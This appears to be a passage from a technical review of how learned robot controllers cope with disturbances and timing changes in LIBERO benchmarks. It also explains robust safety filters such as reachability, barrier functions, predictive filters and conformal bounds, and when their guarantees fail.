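Across all 17 controllers, success rates on the unchanged tasks ranged from 63.8% to 98.5%. They fell by 26.5 points on average under runtime shifts and by about 32 under static ones. The controllers' ranking also changed. FastWAM beat π0.5 by 4.5 points on the unchanged tasks but trailed it by 3.7 under runtime shifts, so someone choosing a controller by its standard score could pick the less robust one.

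Runtime shifts were therefore not harder on average, but unlike static shifts, they can test whether a robot was already moving too fast to handle a sudden change. If a ladder lies across the warehouse aisle before the cart sets off, and the cart detects it from 10 m away while travelling at 2 m/s, it has ample room to stop and only has to recognise the ladder. If someone instead drops the ladder 1.5 m in front of the moving cart, the cart can't stop in time, because its stopping distance at that speed is 2 m. It would have needed only half a metre at 1 m/s, so 2 m/s was too fast for an aisle where people work.

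A change during a run can also happen partway through an action chunk. It can create situations that no starting arrangement includes, such as an empty gripper halfway to the basket with the object behind it on the table.

Comparisons of similar changes support this distinction, as results for changes made before a run poorly predict results for changes made during it, and vice versa. LingBot-VA succeeded in 56.7% of runs when the container that receives the object had moved before the start, but in 29.2% when it moved during the run. When the camera changed, it succeeded in 6.3% of runs if the change was present from the start and 60.8% if it came midway.

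Timing had the largest effect. One static shift, which adds a constant delay or changes how often the controller acts or plans, cut the success rates of 15 of the 17 controllers to 5% or less. The other two still reached 72% and 87%. Temporary delays did much less damage, and π0.5 succeeded in 87.5% of runs despite them. Nearly every controller failed under the constant timing changes, which suggests that the changes were severe, so the result can't be used to predict the effect of the air hockey robots' 40 ms delay. Still, it shows that a controller can score 97% on the standard tasks and almost always fail under a timing change that those tasks never include.

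Observing more often did not reliably help. On five runtime shifts, five of the controllers averaged 21.6% success when they completed a whole chunk of actions before observing again, 24.1% with half a chunk and 19.2% with an eighth. Pausing the robot after a disturbance helped more, raising success by 19 to 28 percentage points for four of the five controllers but lowering it by 16 for the other. Pausing is reasonable for an arm above a table, but a drone has no equivalent response.

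### A lower success rate is not a violation rate

All of the LIBERO benchmarks measure task success. A robot can fail a task harmlessly or complete it dangerously, so the average fall of 26.5 points does not measure how much more often the robots would break a safety constraint. That increase could be smaller than 26.5 points, and some violations will have occurred in runs that count as successes.

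An experiment in *LIBERO-Pro2.0* shows that success and safety can differ widely. During each run, the researchers placed an obstacle in the robot arm's path but left another route open. A controller called Cosmos Policy succeeded in 9.0% of these runs when it received current images, and in 50.0% when the researchers briefly froze its view on an image from before the obstacle appeared. Three of the other four controllers also succeeded more often with the old image.

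One plausible explanation is that the unfamiliar sight of the obstacle disrupted the controllers, while the old image let them continue with a movement that often worked. But a run counts as a success even if the arm touches the obstacle, so some of the extra successes may be runs in which the arm pushed through it. A designer who selected controllers by this score could favour ones that ignore obstacles.

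Simulators can record violations directly. Yuan and colleagues measured the fraction of time each controller spent violating a constraint. For a robot arm, someone would first have to define constraints such as a maximum contact force or a minimum distance from a person.

### Can developers simply widen the benchmarks?

Developers can add the conditions a narrow benchmark lacks and train on them too, which works for the conditions they add. Fei and colleagues trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 successful runs with varied conditions, and its LIBERO-Plus score rose from 67.9% to 79.5%. Its score with changed camera viewpoints rose from 55.6% to 92.8%, but its score with changed starting poses reached only 30.3%.

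*LIBERO-Pro2.0* offers even better evidence for this approach. It fine-tuned π0.5 on a mix of 800 ordinary demonstrations and 800 with five types of disturbance. On tasks held out of this training, average success under the same five types rose from 47.9% to 70.1%. With obstacles in the path, it rose from 19.8% to 96.3%. A weakness that looks fundamental in a benchmark may be fixable with a few hundred extra demonstrations.

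Gains on one benchmark do not necessarily carry over to another. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* also tested the version of OpenVLA-OFT trained on LIBERO-Plus data. That version averaged 59.2% under static shifts, against 59.3% for the version without that training, and it did no better under runtime shifts. It had reached 92.8% on the camera changes in LIBERO-Plus but managed only about 10% on the fixed camera offsets in LIBERO-Pro2.0, so the training evidently did not give the controller a general ability to cope with a moved camera.

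*LIBERO-RIG* (2026), another extension from the same month, varies the hardware set-up, including the camera position, the placement of the robot's base and the height of the table. Two of the models tested succeeded in 74% and 66% of runs on the longer tasks with the original set-up, but in none when the camera position changed.

Conditions can also change together. The 42 shifts in *LIBERO-Pro2.0* allow 861 pairs and 11,480 triples, even before varying their size or timing. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* tests ten pairs and ten triples. In 2,000 repeated trials with pairs of changes, Fei and colleagues found that OpenVLA-OFT consistently did worse than it would if the effects were independent. If they were independent, a change that preserves 80% of successes and another that preserves 70% would together preserve 56%, and testers could skip most combinations.

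The newer benchmark contains similar cases. π0.5 succeeded in 76.9% of runs when the receiving container moved and in 65.3% when the arm lost the object on the way. If the two effects were independent, it would have succeeded in about 54% of runs when both happened, but it succeeded in only 22.9%. Other combinations did little harm, and five controllers still succeeded in 75% to 87% of runs when the object's colour, the table's texture and the lighting all changed.

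The most dramatic result came from changing an object's colour together with the fit between object and container. All five controllers scored 9% to 13%, although they scored 70% or more with each change alone. Those low scores are close to 12.5%, or one task in eight, so every controller may have failed the same seven of the eight test tasks. A flaw in how the developers combined the two changes could produce the same pattern, so the result calls for some caution.

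Testers can widen a simulation benchmark without trying every combination of conditions. They can draw the conditions of each run at random and estimate an overall failure rate, whose precision depends on the number of runs, not on the number of possible combinations. They must still decide which conditions to include and how often each should occur, and the estimate won't account for anything they leave out, such as ladders.

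So far, the LIBERO benchmarks have mostly varied what the robot sees, where objects are and what happens during the task. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* adds timing changes and calibration errors, but it leaves mass, friction, stiffness and damping unchanged, and it represents a dropped object by placing it on the table instead of simulating the fall. These tests therefore provide much more evidence about unfamiliar situations than about errors in the physics model.

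## What can be guaranteed when the model is known to be wrong?

Control theory helps most with the errors that the LIBERO benchmarks leave out, those in the physics model. A designer can prove that a robot is safe without an exact model, given a disturbance bound. Let W be the set of all disturbances within the bound. The designer looks for a set S of states with this property:

for every x in S, some permitted action u keeps f(x, u, w) in S for every w in W

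Control theorists call S a robust controlled invariant set. The same action has to work for every w, because the controller has no advance information about which w will occur. If every state in S satisfies the safety constraints, a robot that starts in S can stay safe indefinitely, whatever values w takes within the bound.

It is easy to find a set of this kind. Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023) point out in their review of the field, *The Safety Filter*, that a robot standing still and clear of fixed obstacles is already in one. It is harder to find a set large enough for the robot to do its job.

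A safety filter intervenes only when the main controller proposes an action that could take the robot out of S. The proof depends only on the filter, so the main controller can be any neural network.

### A robot with uncertain brakes

Suppose a delivery robot, with stronger brakes than the warehouse cart, drives toward an obstacle at 2 m/s. Its commands take effect after 0.1 s. If full braking slows it at a m/s², its stopping distance from speed v is

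0.1v + v²/(2a)

The manufacturer lists the braking deceleration a as 4 m/s², so the robot needs 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7 m to stop. On a wet floor or under a heavy load, a may be as low as 2 m/s², and the robot then needs 0.2 + 1.0 = 1.2 m.

A filter built on the nominal value of 4 m/s² lets the robot keep its speed until it is 0.7 m from the obstacle. If the brakes deliver only 2 m/s², the robot hits the obstacle at √(2² − 2 × 2 × 0.5), or about 1.4 m/s. A robust filter that allows for any braking of 2 m/s² or more orders the robot to brake at 1.2 m:

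| True braking | Nominal filter, brakes at 0.7 m | Robust filter, brakes at 1.2 m |
|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s² | Stops just in time | Stops 0.5 m short |
| 2 m/s² | Hits at 1.4 m/s | Stops just in time |
| 1.5 m/s² | Hits at 1.6 m/s | Hits at 1.0 m/s |

In the last row, the disturbance exceeds the bound, and even the robust filter allows a collision. The impact has only 40% of the energy it has under the nominal filter, but nobody proved this reduction in advance.

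The first row shows that the robust filter is more cautious than necessary when the brakes are good. The robot stops half a metre earlier than it needs to, and with only 0.7 m of free space ahead, the filter limits it to about 1.5 m/s instead of 2 m/s.

The robust safe set contains every state in which the distance p to the obstacle is at least 0.1v + v²/4. How far the robot is inside this set is its spare distance,

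h = p − 0.1v − v²/4

This is the gap that would remain if the controller ordered full braking now and the brakes were as weak as the bound allows. (The formula is for a robot moving at a steady speed. If it is already braking, the calculation has to include the command still on its way to the brakes.)

### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

This robot's safe set follows from school physics, but most robots need a more general method, such as Hamilton-Jacobi reachability. The method treats safety as a game between the controller and an imaginary opponent who chooses the disturbance. According to Hsu and colleagues, the idea goes back to Rufus Isaacs, who studied pursuit and evasion at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s.

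The designer first defines a margin g(x) that is negative in failure states. For the braking robot, g is simply the distance p. The computation then works backward from a final time H:

V_H(x) = g(x)

V_k(x) = min{ g(x), max over u of [ min over w of V_(k+1)(f(x, u, w)) ] }

The value of a state is therefore the smaller of its current margin and the value the controller can guarantee one step later by taking the best action against the worst disturbance in W. After enough steps back in time, V normally stops changing. It then gives the smallest margin the robot will ever have if the controller acts optimally and the disturbance is as harmful as possible.

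The states with V(x) ≥ 0 form the maximal safe set, the largest set that any controller could keep safe within the bound. For the braking robot, V is the spare distance. At 2 m/s, V is 0.3 m when the robot is 1.5 m from the obstacle and −0.2 m when the robot is 1 m away.

A computer does nearly all of this work offline, on a grid of states, and stores V and the best action for each grid point. Online, the filter only uses these stored values to check whether the proposed action keeps V at or above zero for every w in W. If it does, the robot takes that action; otherwise, it takes the stored best action. No filter with the same bound could intervene less, but a controller that keeps pushing toward the obstacle can make the filter switch on and off rapidly, causing jerky motion.

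The minimum over w makes the method robust. Without it, the same computation gives the nominal filter that brakes at 0.7 m.

The main drawback is the size of the grid. With 100 values per state variable, a robot with two variables needs 10,000 grid points and one with six needs a trillion. An arm with seven joints has 14 variables, a position and a speed for each joint, and would need 10^28 points. Hsu and colleagues put the practical limit at about six continuous variables. Researchers have gone beyond this limit by splitting a system into loosely connected parts or by training a neural network to approximate V. A filter that relies on such a network has no guarantee unless something else checks the result.

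Fisac and colleagues tested a reachability filter on a real drone that was learning to fly up and down. They kept the state to two variables, height and vertical speed, by leaving sideways motion to a separate controller. They assumed that unmodelled forces could change the vertical acceleration by up to 1.5 m/s². The learned controller started with all its parameters at zero, so it first let the drone fall. Near the floor, the filter applied full thrust. After about a minute, the learned controller was roughly following a path that came within 10 cm of the floor, and the drone had never crashed.

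### Control barrier functions

A designer who can guess a suitable safe set does not have to compute the largest one. A control barrier function h(x) is zero or positive inside the chosen set and negative outside it. The filter allows only actions that satisfy

h(x(k+1)) − h(x(k)) ≥ −γ h(x(k))

with γ above 0 and at most 1. (Schoellig and colleagues give a more general form, with a function of h in place of γh.) The inequality is equivalent to h(x(k+1)) ≥ (1 − γ) h(x(k)). In each step, h can lose at most a fraction γ of its value, so it never becomes negative if it starts at zero or above. The filter picks the permitted action closest to the one that the main controller proposed.

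The robust version requires the inequality for every disturbance in the bound:

h(f(x, u, w)) − h(x) ≥ −γ h(x) for every w in W

For the braking robot, the spare distance h works as a barrier function. Each tenth of a second at 2 m/s uses up 0.2 m of it. With γ = 1, the robot may keep its speed until h falls to 0.2 m, which happens 1.4 m from the obstacle. With γ = 0.2, h must be at least 1 m, so the filter starts to slow the robot 2.2 m away, and more gently. In either case, full braking never reduces h as long as the brakes deliver at least 2 m/s², so the filter always has a permitted action.

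Some plausible functions lack this property. If the designer used the plain distance p as h, with γ = 0.2, the filter would let the robot travel at 2 m/s until it was 1 m from the obstacle, but with weak brakes the robot needs 1.2 m to stop.

The designer has to find a valid h offline, and there is no general method for doing so. Hsu and colleagues report that existing methods apply only to restricted types of system and work poorly on complex robots. The resulting safe set is also usually smaller than the maximal one, so the filter restricts the robot more than necessary. Online, the filter is fast because it solves a small optimisation problem that covers only the next step.

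If the value function V from reachability is smooth enough, it is a valid barrier function. A designer can then compute V offline, when computing it on a grid is feasible, and use the barrier inequality online to avoid jerky switching.

### Predictive safety filters

A predictive safety filter doesn't store a large safe set at all. At every step, it searches for a plan that begins as close as possible to the proposed action and ends somewhere safe. Schoellig and colleagues write the problem as

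minimise ‖u(0) − u_des‖²

such that x(0) is the current state, x(i+1) = f(x(i), u(i)), every step satisfies the constraints, and x(T) lies in S_f

Here u_des is the proposed action, T is the number of steps in the plan, and S_f is a small terminal set in which the robot can certainly remain, such as standing still clear of the obstacle. The robot carries out only u(0), and then the filter plans again. If it finds no new plan, the robot can follow the rest of the old one as a backup trajectory to the terminal set and stay there.

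The plan has to be long enough for the robot to stop. With steps of 0.1 s and braking of 2 m/s², the delivery robot takes 1.1 s to stop from 2 m/s, so the filter must plan at least 11 steps ahead. If it planned only five steps ahead, the robot could never exceed 0.8 m/s, because no plan starting from a higher speed would end with the robot at rest.

Model error can make the backup trajectory unsafe, because the old plan starts from the state the model predicted and the real robot may be somewhere else. Robust versions plan under stricter constraints than the real ones. They enlarge the obstacles, shrink the terminal set and reserve some of the motors' power for corrections. For the delivery robot, the plan would never use more than 2 m/s² of braking, which even the weakest brakes within the bound can deliver.

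This method moves most of the computation online. Only S_f has to be worked out in advance, but the filter has to solve an optimisation problem over the whole plan at every step, which is especially hard when the dynamics are nonlinear.

Tearle, Wabersich and colleagues (2021) showed in *A predictive safety filter for learning-based racing control* that such a filter can work on a fast machine. They raced a 1:28-scale radio-controlled car, with six state variables, on a track 80 cm wide. The filter planned 60 steps (three quarters of a second) ahead, 80 times a second. It kept the car on the track when a human driver deliberately swerved toward the wall and while a neural network learned to race using DAgger.

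But this filter was not robust in the sense used here, because it assumed that its model was exact. Tearle and colleagues also replaced the hard limit at the edge of the track with a penalty for crossing it, so that the optimisation always had a solution. The proof for the terminal set covered stretches of constant curvature but not the transitions between them.

A simpler related method, model predictive shielding, simulates one fixed fallback, such as full braking, and checks whether it would still work after the proposed action. Hsu and colleagues prove that this can protect a robot in an unmapped place. The robot may take an action only if full braking afterward would still stop it within space its sensors have already found empty.

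The earlier proof for the cart assumed an otherwise empty aisle, but here the robot treats any space it has not yet seen as a possible obstacle. It doesn't have to recognise the ladder in the warehouse aisle, and the designer doesn't have to anticipate ladders. If the delivery robot can see only half a metre of free floor around a corner, the rule limits it to about 1.2 m/s. So a guarantee can cover some situations that nobody anticipated, though this one still assumes that the sensors never mark occupied space as free, that the designer knows the robot's dynamics exactly and that nothing else moves. The designer can relax the second assumption by simulating the weakest braking within a bound.

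The three main filters compare as follows:

| Filter | Offline work | Online work | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamilton-Jacobi reachability | Value and best action at every grid point | Looking up a table | Practical only up to about six state variables |
| Control barrier function | Finding a valid h | A small one-step optimisation | No general way to find h, and often a smaller safe set |
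| Predictive safety filter | A small terminal set | A complete plan at every step | Heavy computing, and short plans limit the robot |

### Error tubes around a planned path

A robot crossing a cluttered room can stray from its planned path, so its planner needs a limit on how far. An error tube is a region around the planned path that the real robot will not leave as long as the disturbances stay within their bound. The planner can then keep the whole tube clear of obstacles, not only the path.

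Suppose feedback shrinks any deviation r at a rate λ, while the model error pushes the robot away at a speed of at most w. Then

rate of change of r ≤ −λr + w

and a robot that starts on its path never gets further than w/λ from it. This is the continuous-time counterpart of the limit e/(1 − L) from the analysis of error growth. If w is 0.1 m/s and λ is 0.5 per second, the tube has a radius of 20 cm, and the delivery robot must plan to stop at least that far from an obstacle.

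For many robots, the ordinary distance to the planned path does not shrink steadily. A drone must tilt before it can move sideways, so it may drift further away at first. A contraction metric instead measures distance with weights for position, speed and angle that can depend on the robot's state. The designer chooses the metric so that, with the right controller and no disturbance, the distance between the real and planned trajectories always shrinks at a rate of at least λ.

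Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2021), in *Model Error Propagation via Learned Contraction Metrics for Safe Feedback Motion Planning*, used neural networks to learn both the dynamics model and the metric from data. For the rope described below, they also learned the controller. Their bound on the model error changes from place to place. If K limits how quickly the error can change, then

error at (x, u) ≤ K × (distance from (x, u) to a training point) + error at that training point

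This holds for every training point, so the planner uses the one that gives the smallest bound. The tube is narrow near the data and wide elsewhere, and the planner may use only a trusted region around the data.

A robot that strays from its path reaches states where the model may be worse, and the added error pushes it further away. Chou and colleagues account for this by reducing the contraction rate. In their rope example, the rate falls from 0.0625 to about 0.02. With their constants for a drone, the reduced rate is negative, so the guaranteed tube keeps widening throughout the plan.

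They tested the method in simulation on a car with four state variables, a drone with six and a rope with 22. The table gives the number of trials in which the robot left its tube:

| Planning method | Car, 50 trials | Drone, 65 trials | Rope, 10 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local bound, inside the trusted region | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average training error as the bound, inside the region | 6 | 14 | 10 |
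| Largest training error as the bound, inside the region | 0, but no plan in 19 | No plan in any trial | 6 |
| Local bound, outside the region allowed | 43 | 65 | 9 |

A single bound used everywhere was too small for some trials and so large in others that the planner found no path.

The guarantee is probabilistic because it depends on five constants that Chou and colleagues estimated from samples. Each estimate has a 97.5% chance of being on the safe side, so the chance that all five are is about 88%. That is low for a robot near people, although no robot left its tube in any of the 125 trials. Planning took between one and nine minutes on average, too slow for a robot that must react to someone walking past.

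### Learning how large the model error is

Data can make the disturbance bound smaller. Suppose the delivery robot measures its braking on many trips and estimates a deceleration of 3.2 m/s² with a standard deviation of 0.2 m/s². A bound of two standard deviations either side runs from 2.8 to 3.6 m/s². At 2.8 m/s², the robot needs about 0.91 m to stop from 2 m/s, so the filter can let it get 29 cm closer than before.

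Gaussian processes are a popular tool for this. A Gaussian process estimates an unknown function from scattered measurements and gives a standard deviation for its estimate at every point. The standard deviation is small near the measurements and grows away from them, so the filter becomes more cautious in unfamiliar states. If the floor surface is one of the inputs, the robot will go back to braking early when it reaches a surface it has never driven on.

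Fisac and colleagues used this method in a second drone flight. The drone began with the same bound of 1.5 m/s². After ten seconds of data, the computer fitted a Gaussian process, took its 95% interval at each state as the new bound and computed a new safe set, all in about two seconds. This set was too large because the estimate from ten seconds of data was overconfident.

The drone did not crash, because the software also checked the bound in flight. When the measured disturbances approached the bound, the software's confidence in the model fell and the filter steered the drone away from the floor. With 20 seconds of data, the computer found a safe set between the first two in size, and the drone resumed its task.

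A third flight tested this check on its own. Partway through, Fisac and colleagues switched on a fan that disturbed the air near the floor. The drone hit the floor repeatedly without the check, but stayed out of the disturbed air with it.

The check can work even if the bound is wrong in some places, because a robot can leave a set only by crossing its boundary. It is enough for the bound to hold on one contour of V between the robot and the obstacle. If the model is wrong within 20 cm of the floor but right at 50 cm, the filter can still keep the drone above 50 cm.

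The drone's filter had a weaker guarantee. The 95% applies to each state separately, not to a whole contour. The numerical methods available to Fisac and colleagues could combine only about 25 states, so in flight they checked only the current state. They describe this check as a useful heuristic that does not guarantee safety overall.

Some methods learn a correction instead of a bound. In *Learning for Safety-Critical Control with Control Barrier Functions*, Taylor, Singletary and colleagues (2019) simulated a two-wheeled, self-balancing Segway with a barrier function that limited how far and how fast it tipped. When the mass and motor parameters in the model were off by up to 15%, the filter let the Segway tip too far. The researchers then trained a neural network to predict how the model error changed h, which is much easier than learning the whole dynamics because h is a single number.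 After ten practice runs, the corrected filter kept the simulated Segway within its limits, and a similar correction worked on a real one.

A correction improves the prediction, but the prediction may still be wrong by an unknown amount. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that safety degrades with any error that remains in the learned estimate. To guarantee safety, the designer would still need a bound on the remaining error, though that bound would probably be smaller than before the correction.

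### Are robust filters too cautious, or too hard to compute?

Worst-case reasoning restricts a robot most when it is around people. Suppose the obstacle in front of the delivery robot is a person who could walk toward it at up to 1.6 m/s. The robot takes 1.1 s to stop with weak brakes, and the person could cover 1.76 m in that time, so the robot must start braking almost 3 m away, even if the person is standing still with their back turned. In a busy corridor it might never move, which roboticists call the freezing robot problem. Hsu and colleagues recall prototype self-driving cars that gave up on merging into moderately busy traffic and took the motorway exit instead.

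A filter can use narrower assumptions about people, for example by basing them on observed movements or by assuming that drivers follow traffic rules. This makes the robot less cautious, but the guarantee holds only for people who behave as assumed.

Recent evidence suggests that the type of intervention matters as much as the size of the bound. In *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025) put a safety filter around learned controllers on a real seven-joint robot arm. The arm did three tasks: sorting blocks while a person reached into the same space, taking blocks handed over by a moving hand, and feeding a dummy face. Most of the controllers were diffusion policies, and the handover task also used SmolVLA, a small vision-language-action model.

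The filter, called PACS, keeps the arm on its intended path and only slows or stops it. Before each small movement, it computes everywhere the arm and the person could reach while the arm brakes, allowing for sensor delay, measurement errors and limits on the person's speed and acceleration. In the sorting task, the arm must be at rest whenever contact is possible. In the other two tasks, it may touch the person, but only below an energy limit.

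With 30 runs for each combination of task and controller, the average success rate was 79% without the filter and 80% with it. Without the filter, the arm broke a safety constraint in every run, for an average of 56% of the time. Moving too fast while contact is possible counts as a violation, so the arm did not necessarily hit someone that often. With the filter, Römer and colleagues recorded no violations.

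A filter based on a control barrier function had a success rate of 43% on the sorting task, compared with 80% for PACS. It steered the arm away from the person and into positions that were not in the demonstrations, where the learned controller often failed to recover. Errors compound in the same way in behaviour cloning, except that here the filter causes the first deviation. The result is evidence against sideways evasion more than against barrier functions themselves, because a designer could probably also use a barrier function to slow the arm along its path.

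PACS did less well in the same paper's simulated tests. On three standard manipulation tasks with a moving obstacle, the original controller succeeded in 91% of runs without any protection, while PACS succeeded in 69% to 72%. The same set-up with the filter switched off succeeded in only 70%, so braking was not the main cause of the drop. Römer and colleagues attribute it to small inaccuracies in converting the controller's commands into joint movements. Someone using the filter would still see the lower success rate.

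These experiments come from one group and one fixed arm, but they show that the limit of about six state variables applies to computing the maximal safe set, not to every guarantee. PACS can handle seven joints because it checks only one braking manoeuvre at a time, and each check takes 0.2 ms. As a result, it rejects any action that this manoeuvre cannot make safe, even if another manoeuvre could.

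Drones and walking robots cannot simply stop, and a fallback for them may be too complicated to design by hand. Hsu and colleagues describe a way to train a neural network as the fallback by reinforcement learning, then check it during operation by computing every state it could lead to within the disturbance bound. The network itself needs no guarantee, because the filter allows an action only if the check succeeds. A poor fallback fails more checks, so the filter blocks more actions, but this does not make the robot less safe.

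## When do these guarantees fail?

Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, write the link between a guarantee and its assumptions as an implication:

(the model satisfies Ĝ) and (the assumptions hold) ⇒ (the real robot satisfies G)

Ĝ is a proven property of the model, and G is the corresponding property of the robot in operation. If an assumption is false, the proof no longer guarantees G, though the robot may still be safe.

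### When the disturbance bound is wrong

*Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Constraint Manifold* (Liu, Bou-Ammar and colleagues, 2024) measures the effects of a known amount of error in a robot's model. Its method, ATACOM, uses the model to transform a learned controller's actions so that the robot stays within its constraints whatever the controller chooses.

When the model is imperfect, these methods can guarantee only that violations stay small. The robot can overstep the constraint by up to about ηω/λ, where ω is the maximum rate at which model error and outside disturbances together push the robot, η limits how fast the constraint's value changes as the robot moves, and λ is the strength of the method's correction. If the constraint is a distance (so η = 1), ω is 0.1 m/s and λ is 10 per second, the robot can overstep by about 1 cm. The designer can allow for this by moving the limit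 1 cm inward, but this works only if the combined push never exceeds ω and the motors can deliver the correction.

In the experiment, Liu and colleagues broke the condition about the motors. A simulated seven-jointed arm had to hit an air hockey puck into a goal while obeying 21 constraints, such as joint limits and the height of the mallet. They gave ATACOM a wrong figure for the arm's maximum speed, between 50% and 150% of the true value, and counted the episodes with at least one constraint violation.

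Overestimating the arm's speed limit generally caused more violations than underestimating it. With an overestimate, ATACOM commanded speeds that the arm could not reach, and the tracking controller cut them back to the true limit, so the arm did not move as the safety calculation required. With an underestimate, the arm could carry out every command, but it hit the puck more slowly and scored less often.

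Even if a model is known to be accurate to within 10%, the designer therefore still needs to know which direction of error is dangerous. This depends on the constraint. Underestimating the arm's speed was the safer mistake in air hockey, but underestimating an arm's strength may cause it to squeeze someone's hand too hard.

Even with the correct speed limit, 0.1% of episodes contained a violation. Liu and colleagues attribute these violations mainly to tracking errors and the low control rate of 50 Hz. The proof assumes that the correction acts continuously, but the simulated controller could change its command only every 20 ms.

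### When the robot misjudges its state

Suppose the warehouse cart measures its position to within 1 cm every tenth of a second and calculates its speed from the difference between two readings. If the two errors have opposite signs, the speed can be wrong by up to 0.2 m/s. A cart that calculates 2 m/s but is really moving at 2.2 m/s needs 2.42 m to stop instead of 2 m.

Liu and colleagues tested the effect of such errors in a simple simulation, where a robot had to reach a target among moving obstacles. These are the success rates over 1,000 runs per setting, with ten obstacles on fixed paths:

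| Obstacles' top speed, relative to the robot's | Exact velocities | Velocities calculated from noisy positions | Obstacles assumed to stand still |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 93% | 55% |
| 100% | 90% | 64% | 34% |
| 150% | 87% | 58% | 24% |

The same safety method went from no failures to failing in almost half the runs when it had no information about how the slowest obstacles were moving. A run fails if the robot collides or runs out of time, so these are not collision rates.

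Li and colleagues collected 423 assumptions from 104 papers on control, verification and runtime assurance and labelled them by subject. About 54% of the labels concerned the model, and only 8.5% concerned sensing or perception. Li and colleagues infer that many analyses rely on accurate sensing without stating that assumption.

### When the written constraint is wrong

In the table above, the robot failed in 10% of runs against obstacles as fast as itself, even though it had their exact velocities. Liu and colleagues found that collisions occurred when several constraints applied at once and no action satisfied them all. The robot could avoid any one obstacle, but the constraints did not stop it from entering a gap that was about to close. Reachability analysis would exclude such states, but it requires the extra computation described in the previous section.

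A constraint can also ignore what the motors can do, like the earlier barrier function that used only the distance to the obstacle.

Some constraints leave out the actual danger. Ahmed, Akash and Begum (2026), in *To Do or Not to Do*, give the example of a robot that spills liquid from a jar, which is a serious hazard in an older person's home but may matter less in a factory. A proof that the robot never comes within 50 cm of anyone doesn't rule out such a spill.

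### When people do something unexpected

To avoid having to plan for the worst case around people, designers usually learn from data how people move, then keep the robot out of a region that will contain the person with probability 1 − δ.

Cheng, Murray and Burdick (2021) argue in *Limits of Probabilistic Safety Guarantees when Considering Human Uncertainty* that such guarantees can't work at the failure probabilities that safety-critical robots require. They found no earlier work of this kind with a failure probability δ below 0.001. If δ is 0.001 for every ten seconds of driving, a violation is expected about every three hours. They estimate that human drivers achieve less than 10⁻⁷ and call for about 10⁻⁸, or one violation in roughly 30 years of continuous driving.

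They used recordings of cars on German motorways to test whether learned models reach that level. They made the task easier than it would be in practice. Every test situation had close matches in the training data, the models knew which lane each driver was heading for, and a prediction had to hold for only two seconds before the robot could plan again.

The most common model, which assumes that deviations follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, was reasonable down to a δ of about 0.01. Below that, drivers left the predicted region far more often than the model predicted. Drivers nearly always keep to their lane but very occasionally swerve, and a bell curve fitted to ordinary driving gives swerves almost zero probability. Combining up to four Gaussians did not help.

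Quantile regression, which draws a region around the required share of observed trajectories, assumes no particular distribution, but it has almost no data on rare trajectories. The smallest δ it could predict accurately fell in proportion as the amount of data grew. Extrapolating from this, Cheng and colleagues estimate that reaching 10⁻⁸ would take trillions of kilometres of driving. All US cars and trucks drove about five trillion in 2018.

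The argument against guarantees that rest only on observed behaviour is strong, but it does not apply equally to every robot. A robot will not necessarily hit a person who leaves the predicted region, and a slow robot with limited force can tolerate more wrong predictions than a car. The figure of trillions of kilometres also comes from extrapolating a measured trend by several orders of magnitude.

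Cheng and colleagues propose that robots rely instead on explicit rules of interaction, for example that a driver won't pretend to yield and then accelerate into a merging car. This reduces the need for data on rare events, but it replaces a statistical assumption with the assumption that everyone follows the rules. Later work on conformal prediction has made progress on a different problem, how people react to the robot, but is still far from reaching 10⁻⁸.

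### When calibration data differ from conditions in use

Conformal prediction turns the past errors of any predictor into an error bound. Suppose a robot predicts where pedestrians will walk. The designer takes N recorded walks that the predictor has not seen, and for each one notes the largest distance between the predicted and the actual path. To cover a new walk with probability 1 − α, the designer sorts these errors from smallest to largest and uses the one at position

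k = (N + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

With 99 walks and α = 0.1, k is 90. If the new walk is comparable to the old ones, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has at least a 90% chance of being no larger than the 90th smallest recorded error. This holds for a neural network predictor of any size and for any distribution of errors.

The technical term for "comparable" is exchangeable, meaning that the order of the walks, old and new, carries no information. If the designer records the walks on weekday mornings and uses the robot on a Saturday, the 90% guarantee no longer follows. Even when the guarantee does follow, it is an average over all situations. The bound could hold every time in empty corridors, which make up 90% of the data, and never in crowded ones.

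Rare events are also a problem for conformal prediction. If N + 1 is smaller than 1/α, k is larger than N and the bound is infinite. For α = 10⁻⁸, the designer would need about 100 million recorded walks to get a finite bound.

A robot can make its own calibration data out of date. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a pedestrian who behaves differently in front of a slow car and an accelerating one. A bound calibrated on data from the slow car may let the car drive faster, which changes what the pedestrian does. In the paper's simulation, the pedestrian moved away from the car, but the predictor did not account for this reaction. A bound calibrated without the car should have contained 90% of the pedestrian's paths but contained almost none. Many of these misses may have been harmless,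 since the pedestrian was moving away.

Their remedy is to collect new data after every change of controller and enlarge the bound before the next one:

new radius = calibrated radius + β × (largest change in the robot's actions)

where β limits how strongly people's paths can respond to the robot. With this addition, the bound met its 90% target throughout the simulation. But β is itself a disturbance bound, this time for people, and measuring it is difficult. *Safe Probabilistic Planning for Human-Robot Interaction using Conformal Risk Control* (2026) instead gives the calibration data decaying weights to account for changes over time. Its guarantee covers a single time step, which doesn't add up to a safe run.

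The same feedback affects perception. In *Perceive With Confidence*, Dixit, Mei and colleagues (2024) calibrated an obstacle detector for a four-legged robot by enlarging the boxes it draws around furniture. Larger boxes send the robot along different routes, so it sees the furniture from new angles, where the detector may do worse. When they calibrated on the average over viewpoints, the detector missed obstacles in more than the permitted share of 100 new simulated rooms, at every limit they tried. The error rate stayed within every limit when they made the boxes large enough for the worst viewpoint in each calibration room. The guarantee still requires representative calibration rooms in which nothing moves.

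### Robots that plan from camera images

Many newer robots use a learned world model instead of a hand-written description of their state. The model is a neural network that compresses each camera image into a list of numbers, called a latent state, and predicts how the list changes when the robot acts. These numbers usually have no physical meaning, so an engineer cannot derive a disturbance bound from the weight of a load or the slope of a floor.

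In *Pixels to Proofs*, Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026) get the bound from conformal prediction. They calibrate the world model's one-step error on held-out data and use it to build an error tube around each plan. They also train a classifier to recognise latent states that break a constraint, and require the tube to avoid those states.

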